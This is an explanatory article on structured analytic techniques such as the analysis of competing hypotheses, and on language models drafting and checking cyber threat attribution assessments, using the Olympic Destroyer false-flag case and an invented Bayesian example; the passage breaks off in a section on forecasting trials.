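# Structured analytic techniques as a check on AI-generated cyber threat assessments

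## Threat assessments, analytic techniques and language models

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step written procedures that intelligence analysts follow to show their reasoning and limit errors of judgement. They are central to the methods of American intelligence agencies, and security companies have adopted them to study hacking groups. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft some of the documents that analysts used to write alone, and some practitioners want to apply the techniques to these drafts. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what the techniques are for, since the intelligence officers who designed them were thinking of human errors.

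A cyber threat assessment is a written judgement about who is behind hostile computer activity, what they can do or what they will do next. A typical assessment might be that hackers working for a foreign government probably broke into a telephone company, that they have the tools to stay hidden in such a network for months, and that they are likely to try other telephone companies. Analysts call the judgement of who carried out an intrusion or attack "attribution". Much of the assessment depends on it, because a group's record is often the best guide to what it will do next.

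Government agencies and private firms write these assessments for readers ranging from technicians who decide what to block on a network to ministers. Firms that have published their methods include Palo Alto Networks, whose research team is called Unit 42, and Trend Micro, whose business unit TrendAI tracks more than 230 sets of intrusions. Identifying the culprit matters a great deal to a government because, as Rupp and Paulus (2023) point out in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, its choice of political response depends primarily on whether it knows who is behind an operation. A company has less at stake, but Unit 42 warns that naming the wrong culprit can lead its customers to spend money on the wrong defences, and that publicly naming a destructive group can provoke retaliation.

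### What goes into an attribution

Investigators start by examining the malicious software and how its authors wrote it, the servers and internet addresses the attackers used, the commands they typed, the hours they worked, the victims they chose and the mistakes they made, such as leaving a programmer's nickname in a file. Many teams sort this material with the Diamond Model, whose four corners are the adversary, their capabilities, their infrastructure and the victim.

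Analysts name a group late in the process, if at all. In an example from Unit 42, one bank receives an email with a malicious attachment, a second bank reports an infection with the identical file, and a blog post links the file to a suspected campaign. That is enough for an "activity cluster", a provisional grouping of events that seem to belong together, even if nobody knows who is responsible. The team then normally watches a cluster for at least six months before treating the activity as the work of a single group, and it gives the group a permanent name only when several reliable sources support all four corners of the diamond. This can take many years. Unit 42 described the Bookworm malware in 2015, and in 2025 it finished linking the malware to a group it calls Stately Taurus.

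Attributing a cyber attack can mean identifying the machine it came from, the person at the keyboard or the party ultimately responsible. Lin argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that which one to identify depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. Identifying the machine may be enough for a defender who only needs to cut off an attack, but a foreign minister who wants to impose sanctions needs more than that.

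*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into similar layers. The technical layer covers how the intruders got in, the operational layer covers the design of the attack and the profile of the attacker, and the strategic layer covers who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical layer to the strategic. Forensic traces can establish how the intruders entered, but they don't directly show motive. Analysts have to form and test hypotheses about it, and their strategic conclusions may contain a good deal of assumption. Rid and Buchanan add that more technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain, which matters when a machine can produce such detail with almost no effort.

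### Why attribution is hard

An analyst sees only part of the evidence, from the networks their employer monitors and the reports others publish. Much of this evidence also fits many suspects, because attackers rent the same servers, buy the same malware and use the same free tools. In *Threat Attribution Framework*, which describes TrendAI's method, Hilt warns that even several technical indicators together may not be enough for an attribution.

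Some attackers also plant a false flag, which is evidence meant to make someone else look responsible, such as a comment in a foreign language or a tool associated with a rival group. Hilt concludes that any scheme for weighing evidence has to assume that some of it is deliberately misleading. This sets attribution apart from most problems of diagnosis, because a hacking group, unlike a disease, can read what is published about it and adjust the evidence it leaves.

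The last difficulty is that analysts seldom learn whether an attribution was right. Few intrusions reach a court, and accused governments usually deny involvement. Security companies cannot simply check their answers against one another either. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups, notes that different organisations' definitions of a group may overlap only in part, and that they may disagree about which activity belongs to it. Because organisations cannot judge the result, they judge the procedure instead. This gives written techniques much of their appeal in this field, but the lack of confirmed results also makes it hard to show that the techniques work.

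### Where the techniques came from

The techniques predate the internet's security problems. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, drew on experimental psychology to argue that analysts see what they expect to see. They settle early on an explanation that fits, then collect support for it without noticing that the same evidence would support other explanations. Heuer thought that warning analysts about this would not cure it, and that they should instead write down their reasoning so that they and others could inspect it. The CIA published his argument as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, in 1999.

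Heuer's best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst rates each item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The most useful evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another. If five suspected groups all send phishing emails, an investigator can learn almost nothing from a phishing email about which of them sent it.

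In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgement and asks what happens if each is false. For instance, an attribution may depend on the assumption that only one group has a particular piece of malware, and it may no longer hold if that group has sold it. Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the favoured judgement, whatever that person believes.

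Two failures turned such methods from advice into official policy. American intelligence agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. That judgement appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint report. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, lists the Iraq estimate among those that included statements of confidence without explaining what they meant. Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished reports were timely, objective, independent of politics and faithful to "the standards of proper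 analytic tradecraft". ODNI set out those standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015.

The result is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, with later technical amendments), contains nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and clearly distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements. They must also assess plausible alternative hypotheses, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgements, and make the most accurate judgement they can, even when a vaguer one would be safer. The other two standards cover relevance to the reader and the use of charts and other visual material. ICD 203 does not prescribe ACH or any other technique by name, but it requires analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on and explain what follows if they are wrong,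 which is in effect a key assumptions check.

In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), an office within the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation, oversees standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts. Its *Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA, 2025) tells them to evaluate differing hypotheses systematically, record that they have done so, and consider using structured techniques to guard against bias.

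### Words for probability

Analysts mostly write "likely" where a statistician would write 70%. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early work on estimates, recalls an estimate on a possible attack on Yugoslavia. He says the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then find language that would convey exactly that to the reader. But readers differ over what the words mean, so the United States and Britain now assign a range of percentages to each term. Britain's Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version.

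| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (PHIA yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
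| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The scales are not quite interchangeable. An American analyst who puts the chance of a second attack at 42% must call it "unlikely", while a British colleague with the same number would write "realistic possibility", which sounds much more alarming. Neither scale has a term for certainty. The American bands cover every figure from 1% to 99%, but the British bands leave gaps, so a judgement of 50% or 78% falls between two bands.

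PHIA prefers words to bare numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. PHIA also wants the yardstick to eliminate sentences such as "if this happens then that might follow", which sound like judgements but do not commit the writer to one.

A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the seven-point American scale restrictive and cumbersome, and thinks analysts seldom consult it. In the private sector, Unit 42 has adopted the American terms for its own reports.

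### Why confidence is a separate statement

Both standards distinguish probability from analytic confidence, which are easily confused. Probability is how likely an event is, while analytic confidence is how well founded the judgement is, given the quality of the sources, the amount of missing information and the analyst's understanding of the subject. For example, an analyst can have high confidence in the judgement that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

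The distinction between probability and confidence matters in attribution. Suppose two assessments judge it "likely" that the same group was behind an intrusion, one based on a year of the company's own network records and the other on a single blog post. The probabilities are the same, but the second judgement could change within a week, and a reader who is about to accuse a foreign government should know that. PHIA therefore has analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it.

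The American rule, set out in ODNI's directive, is blunter and forbids a report to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. It rules out sentences such as "We have high confidence that the group will likely strike again," because a hurried reader will take the two phrases as one measure. Security companies often state only a confidence level, as in "We attribute this activity to the group with high confidence," which leaves the reader to guess the probability.

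### Grading the sources

Because a judgement depends on the quality of its evidence, analysts also grade each item of evidence. Many use the Admiralty code, which takes its name from British naval intelligence. It gives each item a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

The letters run from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for one with a history of invalid information. The numbers run from 1, for information that other independent sources confirm, to 5, for information that is improbable and contradicts what else is known. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for judging. Analysts assign the letter and number separately because any source, whatever its history, can pass on true or false information.

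The rating depends heavily on whether the sources are independent. If three security blogs report the same finding, but two of them took it from the first, there is only one source. Analysts call this circular reporting, and an item that deserves a 2 can easily get a 1 as a result.

Companies have adapted the code to digital evidence. In TrendAI's version, as Hilt describes it, a single internet address starts at D4 because attackers constantly rent and swap addresses. A custom-built malware loader starts at A2 because it takes effort to make and tends to reappear across campaigns. TrendAI keeps these starting scores fixed so that two analysts with the same evidence get the same scores. Unit 42 lets its researchers adjust them. It also starts an address at a credibility of 4, but researchers can raise its credibility if, for example, investigators find the address written into the malware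 during a live case.

The second scale has changed meaning somewhat. In its original use, the number rates whether a report is true. But an internet address in a server log is usually accurate, and the 4 means that it reveals little about who was behind it. Hilt explicitly defines credibility as how strongly the information connects to the actor. This is reasonable to measure, but it is closer to diagnostic value than to truth, and someone who reads "doubtful" next to a correctly logged address could easily misunderstand it.

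### How a language model drafts an assessment

A language model continues a piece of text, one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own it has no information about last week's intrusion, so developers usually add a retrieval step. When an analyst asks a question, software searches a store of reports, logs and earlier assessments and pastes the most relevant passages into the prompt, the text that the model continues. The model condenses the passages and then drafts the assessment in the form the prompt specifies, including key judgements, probability words and a confidence level if the developer has asked for them.

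Larger systems split the job among several agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with a task and some tools, such as a search engine or a malware database. One agent may gather material, another write a draft, and a third criticise the draft and send it back for revision. They may all be copies of the same model with different instructions.

A model's text is grounded when each claim in it rests on the evidence the model was given. Retrieval makes grounding easier to achieve but does not guarantee it, because the model was also trained on years of published threat reports. If the prompt mentions a tool that those reports tie to a famous group, the model may name that group in the draft even if nothing in the case file supports it.

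SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes a working system of this kind, which the security company built to turn published threat reports into structured data. One component reduces each web page to plain text, and three others then process that text by calling a language model. The first of these collects the attackers' domains and internet addresses, and the second collects the fingerprints of malicious files. The third breaks the story into separate actions, infers their order and links them to the group identified in the report as responsible. SentinelOne tested the system on a modest set of 343 indicators, using five models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

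The instructions to the models read a little like a tradecraft manual. The models grade the evidence for each decision as high for explicit statements in the report, medium for strong implications, and low for weak or speculative cues, which they are told to ignore. They are also told not to treat a lack of evidence for one label as evidence for another. SentinelOne noticed that the models' accuracy changed measurably when the developers reworded the names of fields and labels, though a harmless synonym would presumably not confuse a person. The system does not do attribution itself, since it takes the culprit's name from a report that someone else has written.

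The CIA has gone further. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also reports that Ellis plans to put AI "coworkers" in the agency's analytic software to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis said, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," but drafting a key judgement seems to require some of that thinking. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no human took part in writing the first report. The CIA has not made public the report's subject or whether its judgements were right.

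ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, the American agencies' directive on the subject, leaves analytic bias to ICD 203. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) observes that ICD 203 does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. AI-generated drafts therefore have to meet standards written with human analysts in mind, and practitioners disagree about how.

Some would have the model apply the structured techniques itself. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, for example, argues that AI can now test competing hypotheses at a scale that used to take too much time and labour. Others, including McMahon, hold that a human analyst must own the assessment and answer for it, which suggests that human reviewers should apply the techniques. The most sceptical would replace the techniques with scoring and statistics. They can cite *Assessing the Value of Structured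 Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), which found that U.S. intelligence agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques improve analysis.

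## How the analysis of competing hypotheses audits an attribution

### The Olympic Destroyer attack

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware spread through computers that served the Games and began wiping files. Display screens and the Wi-Fi failed, and the Olympic website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets. At a nearby ski resort the gates and lifts stopped working. Researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer, and over the next few weeks they and the press connected it to hackers from China, North Korea and Russia.

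Each connection had some evidence behind it. The Israeli company Intezer found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool that the Chinese group APT3 had used. But Cisco's threat research team, Talos, pointed out later that month that APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, which anyone can download for free. The evidence for North Korea was that the malware erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as did a tool of the Lazarus group, which many researchers believe to be North Korean. Published reports had already described that routine, so anyone could have imitated it. The malware also spread in much the same way as NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that Britain blamed on Russia. Microsoft announced that it had found one of NotPetya's exploits in Olympic Destroyer, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

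The security company Recorded Future also noticed similarities to Lazarus malware but declined to name a culprit. Its paper *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* warned that "casual or incomplete analysis can yield seemingly cohesive narratives" about any of the three countries.

The most striking clue was in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools write into the files they produce. It lists the tools and versions used to build a program, so it can help identify the author's working environment. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that an automated comparison found a 100% match between the header of the file-wiping component and headers in known Lazarus malware, and that no other file known to Kaspersky had the same header.

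Some of Kaspersky's researchers still had doubts. Lazarus had no obvious motive, and Kim Jong-un's sister attended the ceremony. Lazarus also normally protected its malware with passwords of at least 30 characters, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". So the researchers re-examined the file. According to their technical article on Securelist, the header listed components of Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming package, but the program contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When they built an almost identical program with the 2010 version, its header was completely different. Someone had copied Olympic Destroyer's header from a Lazarus file. The researchers also found another version of the wiper, compiled soon after the attack on the resort, whose header appeared genuine. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it.

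This ruled out the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who had planted it. Cisco Talos noted that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources might know more, but would be the least likely to share it. In October 2020 the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that a particular GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. That wording would break the American rule against mixing confidence and likelihood in one sentence. On the same day the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against six officers of that unit, two of whom it accused of developing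 parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court has tested the charges, and the announcement stresses that the officers are presumed innocent, but few attributions have this much official support.

### Heuer's eight steps

A 100% match might persuade an analyst to stop looking. Heuer designed ACH to prevent this. Few people can keep several hypotheses in mind and compare every item of evidence with all of them, so *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book, has analysts do it on paper in eight steps.

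The analyst first lists every possible hypothesis, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, before judging any of them. More than about seven hypotheses are hard to manage. The analyst may drop a hypothesis once there is positive evidence against it, but should keep one that merely lacks support. Heuer's example is deception, because a competent deceiver leaves few signs of it. In 1998 American agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then it did. Heuer thinks the analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see the preparations if India was hiding them. Similarly, anyone investigating Olympic Destroyer needed "someone imitating Lazarus" on the list. If the list had only Lazarus and the Chinese groups, an analyst who discovered the forged header would have had no hypothesis that explained it.

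In step two, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including their own assumptions. For each hypothesis, they ask what they should see if it is true and note anything missing. The weak password and the lack of a motive belong on this list as much as the shared code does.

In step three the analyst draws a table, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in one row at a time. Each cell records whether the item is consistent with the hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant. Heuer considers this step the most important because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. The Mimikatz code in Olympic Destroyer was not diagnostic, since any of the suspects could have downloaded it.

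In step four, the analyst rewords or combines hypotheses and removes from the table any evidence that does not help to choose between them. The removed items go on a separate list so that a later reader can see what the analyst considered.

The analyst works down the columns only in step five, judging each hypothesis as a whole. The aim is to reject hypotheses, and the one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Heuer calls this "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a minus sign cannot show how strongly an item conflicts with a hypothesis. He writes that the analyst, "not the matrix, must make the decision", and he tells analysts who disagree with the result to look for the factor they left out of the matrix.

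In step six, the analyst checks the few items the result depends on most. This means asking what would follow if one of them were wrong or misleading, considering whether an adversary could have planted it, and, if necessary, going back to the original material rather than relying on someone else's reading of it. Kaspersky's researchers did essentially this when they compared the header with the program.

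The last two steps, seven and eight, are to tell the reader how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones, and to name future observations that would change the judgement. ODNI's standards also include naming such indicators.

The completed table also records how the analyst reached the conclusion, which makes ACH useful for auditing. A reviewer who receives a finished draft can treat its conclusion as one hypothesis among several, enter the evidence it cites, and add the evidence it leaves out. If the reviewer and the author disagree, they can trace the disagreement to a specific cell.

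### Adding up the minuses

Heuer left the notation to the analyst and suggested pluses and minuses, or letters. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version with numbers. The analyst rates evidence +2 if it is highly consistent with a hypothesis, +1 if consistent, 0 if neutral or not applicable, −1 if inconsistent and −2 if highly inconsistent, then adds up only the negative ratings.

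Counting only the negative ratings can give odd results. In an example from the same paper, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so ACH ranks B as more likely, although four of the five items strongly favour A and only one weakly favours B.

The rule comes from Heuer's observation that anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits a favourite hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that it also comes from a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a general law but never prove it, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence analysts mostly deal with questions about particular events, such as whether a country is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single piece of contrary evidence rarely settles those. Mandel and colleagues also object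 that ACH never defines "consistent" and doesn't make analysts consider how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. In their own experiment, ACH did not make analysts more accurate.

Heuer mentioned a more exact alternative, in which the analyst replaces the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The analyst can then combine these figures with the starting probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

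### An invented case

Suppose a language model drafts an assessment of an attack that wiped a shipping company's computers, and concludes that Group N was "likely" responsible. The case and its numbers are invented. A reviewer considers three hypotheses and gives each a starting probability based on the groups' past behaviour: N did it (.50), Group R did it while imitating N (.25), or ordinary criminals did it (.25).

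The three items of evidence are code that the malware shares with N's earlier malware, a security vendor's report that names N, and forged file metadata that matches N's files. The table shows how probable each item is under each hypothesis, with a plausible ACH rating in brackets.

| | Group N | Group R imitating N | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | .50 | .25 | .25 |
| Code overlap | .80 (+2) | .50 (+1) | .10 (−1) |
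| Vendor report naming N | .70 (+1) | .60 (+1) | .30 (0) |
| Forged file metadata | .05 (−2) | .60 (+1) | .10 (−1) |
| ACH total | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The forgery gets a probability of only .05 under N because a group has little reason to fake its own fingerprint, whereas R would want to fake N's.

For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the sum of P(E given H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to one. If the items of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis, the reviewer can multiply their probabilities under a hypothesis to get P(E given H).

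Suppose first that the draft mentions only the code overlap and the vendor report. The calculation is:

- Group N: .50 × .80 × .70 = .2800
- Group R: .25 × .50 × .60 = .0750
- Criminals: .25 × .10 × .30 = .0075

These add up to .3625, and .2800 divided by .3625 is 77%. On ODNI's scale, "likely" covers 55–80%, so the draft's "likely" is the right word for the evidence it mentions.

Now suppose a news site has repeated the vendor's findings, and the model lists the article as a further source. If the reviewer counts it as new evidence and multiplies by .70, .60 and .30 again, N rises to 81% and "likely" becomes "very likely", although the article is not independent evidence. Once the vendor has published its report, a news site is about as likely to repeat it whoever carried out the attack, so the article should leave N at 77%. The vendor's report may also be partly a duplicate, if the vendor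 named N because it had noticed the same shared code. Without the report, N would be at 73%.

The metadata makes far more difference. If the reviewer leaves out the news article and adds the forgery, the products become .01400 for N, .04500 for R and .00075 for the criminals. N falls to 23%, or "unlikely", and R rises to 75%.

| Evidence counted | N | R | Criminals | US term for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
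| Code overlap and vendor report | 77% | 21% | 2% | likely |
| The same, plus a copy of the report | 81% | 18% | 1% | very likely |
| Code overlap, vendor report and forged metadata | 23% | 75% | 1% | unlikely |

The forgery is twelve times as probable if R was responsible as if N was. The vendor report names N, but it is only about 1.2 times as probable if N was responsible as if R was, so it is hardly diagnostic.

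### What the tally misses

With all three items in the table, R also ranks first under ACH, because it has no negative ratings. But N ties with the criminals at −2, while Bayes' rule makes N about 19 times as probable. The tally scores the criminals' two mild inconsistencies the same as N's one serious one. It also leaves out the code overlap in N's favour and N's higher starting probability. A company that relied on the tally might wastefully spend as much on investigating criminals as on investigating N.

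The tally is even less helpful before the reviewer adds the metadata. N and R both total zero, even though N is nearly four times as probable.

One advantage of the tally is that copying the vendor report leaves the totals unchanged, because the report has no negative ratings. But this only holds for evidence that contradicts no hypothesis. If the draft lists the metadata finding twice, N's total falls to −4 and the criminals' to −3, so N drops to last place.

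Neither method can detect an invented row. Suppose the model made up the metadata finding, perhaps because its training data described Olympic Destroyer, and the real file contains no forgery. Both the tally and Bayes' rule would favour R, and the reviewer would replace a reasonable judgement about N with a false accusation against R, based on a table that looks just as thorough as before. This example doesn't show how often models invent or duplicate evidence, but it does show that one such row can change the verdict.

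ACH can catch the error in step six if someone checks the source, and the arithmetic can show where to look. Removing the vendor report from the full table lowers N from 23% to 21%, removing the code overlap lowers it to 15%, and removing the metadata raises it to 77%. A reviewer with time for only one check should therefore open the file and examine its metadata. Rereading the draft or asking whether the finding sounds plausible would not help. In the Olympic case, Kaspersky's comparison system correctly reported a 100% match, and the researchers discovered what it meant only because they had the malware itself.

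### Uncertain numbers and ambiguous evidence

Bayes' rule has its own weakness, because somebody has to supply the probabilities. The figure of .05 for the forged metadata is reasonable only if N would hardly ever fake its own fingerprint. But N might do so in the hope that investigators would discover the forgery and conclude that someone had framed N. If the reviewer raises the figure to .20 to allow for this, N's probability goes back up from 23% to 55% and overtakes R's. Securelist considered such a double bluff by Lazarus and thought it improbable, because attackers cannot easily judge how skilled the researchers will be, which makes the plan unreliable. This seems right, but it is an argument about motives and doesn't yield a precise number.

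More data will not necessarily help either. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) used Bayes' rule to combine traces from several campaigns by the same hackers, such as their time zones, tools and use of anonymity services. In a simulation with eight groups and 96 campaigns, the system named the right group 30.7% of the time. A simpler method that used one campaign at a time was right 43.2% of the time, although the difference was not statistically significant. On average, the system gave its answers a probability of 13.7%, barely above the 12.5% that each group started with. According to Weinberg, the groups' traces were too alike: the average similarity was .848 between campaigns by the same group and .802 between campaigns by different groups. The system also converts similarity into probability with a simple formula instead of observed frequencies, which may have contributed to the poor result, but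 any formula would probably struggle with evidence that fits every suspect almost equally well.

Other researchers have tried to fix the reasoning by representing contradictions explicitly. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) presents InCA, a system that combines probabilities with formal arguments for and against each suspect. An analyst can add rules for deception, so that a clue pointing to one group also generates the counter-argument that someone else planted it. InCA can also handle uncertain evidence. AMBARGO is another formal approach, intended for ambiguous evidence.

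*Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) applies a related method to data from a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams of hackers attack one another. It distinguishes strict rules, which always hold, from defeasible rules, which hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. "Whoever used this exploit before is the culprit" would be a sensible defeasible rule, and evidence of deception could defeat it. This shows why a clue has stopped counting better than a column of minuses does. But the argumentation model treats statements obtained from evidence as facts that are always true. If a language model invented the metadata finding and nobody checked it against the file, it would be entered as a fact.

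## The case for having the model apply the techniques itself

An ACH table takes a long time to fill in. Seven hypotheses and forty items of evidence make 280 cells, and somebody has to make a judgement for each. Few private companies can take several trained analysts off other work for a day to examine one report. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk at a security conference, Roberts (2025) complained that structured analytic techniques are difficult to learn, use and teach, need a team to work well, and take too long. Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, wants language models to do the laborious part.

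The argument holds even if the model is worse than a trained team, because in many companies the realistic alternative is one analyst with an hour to spare, who skips the techniques altogether. Roberts made a similar point at the end of his talk, saying that an AI system only has to beat the best human available.

A model could also fill in a table for every draft, including the routine ones, and then redo the table with each item of evidence removed in turn. No team would attempt either. In the invented shipping case, removing items one at a time would have led the reviewer straight to the forged metadata.

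*From Laboratories to Language Models*, an article in Georgetown University's security studies journal (GSSR), goes further and argues that models could make it possible to enforce standards that are now mostly aspirational. Official standards tell analysts to assess plausible alternatives, but readers can't easily tell whether an analyst did so diligently, and nobody can punish an omission they can't detect. If a widely available model keeps producing the same strong objection to a report, and the report doesn't address it, readers could fairly treat the omission as negligence.

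GSSR also suggests using models to test whether the techniques work. A researcher cannot give the same analysts the same case twice, once with ACH and once without, because they would remember it the second time. The researcher can easily do this with a model, repeat it thousands of times and compare the predictions. American agencies have made little effort to run such tests on people, so being able to run them on models may be the best argument for the approach. It also means that the approach should be judged by the results.

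### Roberts's three tools

Roberts built three small web applications, each for one technique. The simplest does starbursting, in which analysts brainstorm questions instead of answers, starting with who, what, when, where, why and how. When he tried it on a ransomware attack against a hospital, it produced questions such as who carried out the attack and what ransom they demanded. The questions are sensible, but an investigator would probably have asked most of them anyway.

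The ACH tool works in stages:

1. The analyst types in a question, and a first call to the model returns a list of hypotheses.
2. A second set of calls asks for evidence for and against each hypothesis.
3. A third set of calls scores the hypotheses against the evidence.
4. The program exports the results as a spreadsheet for the analyst to review.

According to a summary of the accompanying blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, the model was GPT-4 and the scores run from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for). The program totals the scores and ranks the hypotheses. The analyst can then add evidence, change scores and make the final decision.

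The calls are separate to keep the first hypothesis from dominating the evaluation. *SATs for LLM Agentic Systems*, a set of online design notes, warns that this happens when the model is told to generate and evaluate hypotheses in a single prompt. Heuer saw a similar early commitment in human analysts.

Unlike Heuer's method, Roberts's tool adds up the evidence in favour as well as the evidence against, so a hypothesis can reach the top by collecting a lot of support. This makes it a different technique with the same name, though not necessarily a worse one.

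A bigger problem is that the tool starts with only a question. Until the analyst adds something, the "evidence" in the table is whatever the model can produce from its training. Roberts tested the tool by asking who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a compression program used on many Linux systems. The culprit had not been publicly confirmed, so nobody could have checked whether the table was right.

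The third tool does a key assumptions check on a finished report. Roberts gave it a Strider Technologies report on North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false names, and it returned about 30 assumptions of what he called varying quality. One of them, that these workers use false identities and front companies to get into Western businesses, is an explicit claim in the report. An assumption worth checking would be one that the report relies on without arguing for it, for instance that a front company still has the same owners as a year ago.

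Roberts also had to split the report into pieces because it was too long for the model, which then often missed relevant evidence in other pieces. Newer models can read much longer documents at once, so this limitation probably no longer applies.

Roberts does not report how accurate any of the three tools is. He presents them as help for analysts, not as a replacement, and his case for them is that they make the techniques quick enough to use. That leaves open whether the resulting judgements are any better, a question other researchers have approached in several ways.

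### Early trials

In *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence*, Coulthart, Keller and Young (2023) gave GPT-4 Heuer's eight steps and asked it whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. They also supplied background because the model's training data ended before the 2022 invasion. The model offered three hypotheses: Russia would use the weapons, fight only a conventional war, or use the weapons only as a bargaining tool. It then produced a table, chose the third hypothesis and listed future developments to watch for.

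Coulthart and colleagues compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst. The hypotheses also overlap, since a country can fight a conventional war and make nuclear threats at the same time. Evidence that Russia was doing both would fit two columns equally well, so it would not help an analyst choose between them.

A year later, *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on three exercises used to train intelligence analysts. Each hides a fictional plot among dozens of reports, some of them irrelevant. In one, terrorists load a radioactive bomb onto the *Holland Queen*, a container ship bound for Boston. The models' output described the ship and the people connected with it, but never mentioned that its cargo might be dangerous.

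Yousuf and colleagues then gave the models an "evidence tree", an external record for grouping related facts and building hypotheses from them. The tree helped most with the largest exercise, which had 111 reports, but the models' reasoning remained superficial. Preliminary tests with o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, went substantially better. The better model may therefore have mattered more than the added structure, and results from the GPT-4 period are weak evidence of what current models can do.

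### A test with known answers

Forecasting offers a better test than attribution, because a researcher can wait and see whether a forecast was right. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year. The researchers put each question to each model with 38 prompts. The plainest was just a request for a probability, and the others added an instruction, such as to list pros and cons or to simulate a debate. Several resembled structured analytic techniques, such as the premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and explains why.

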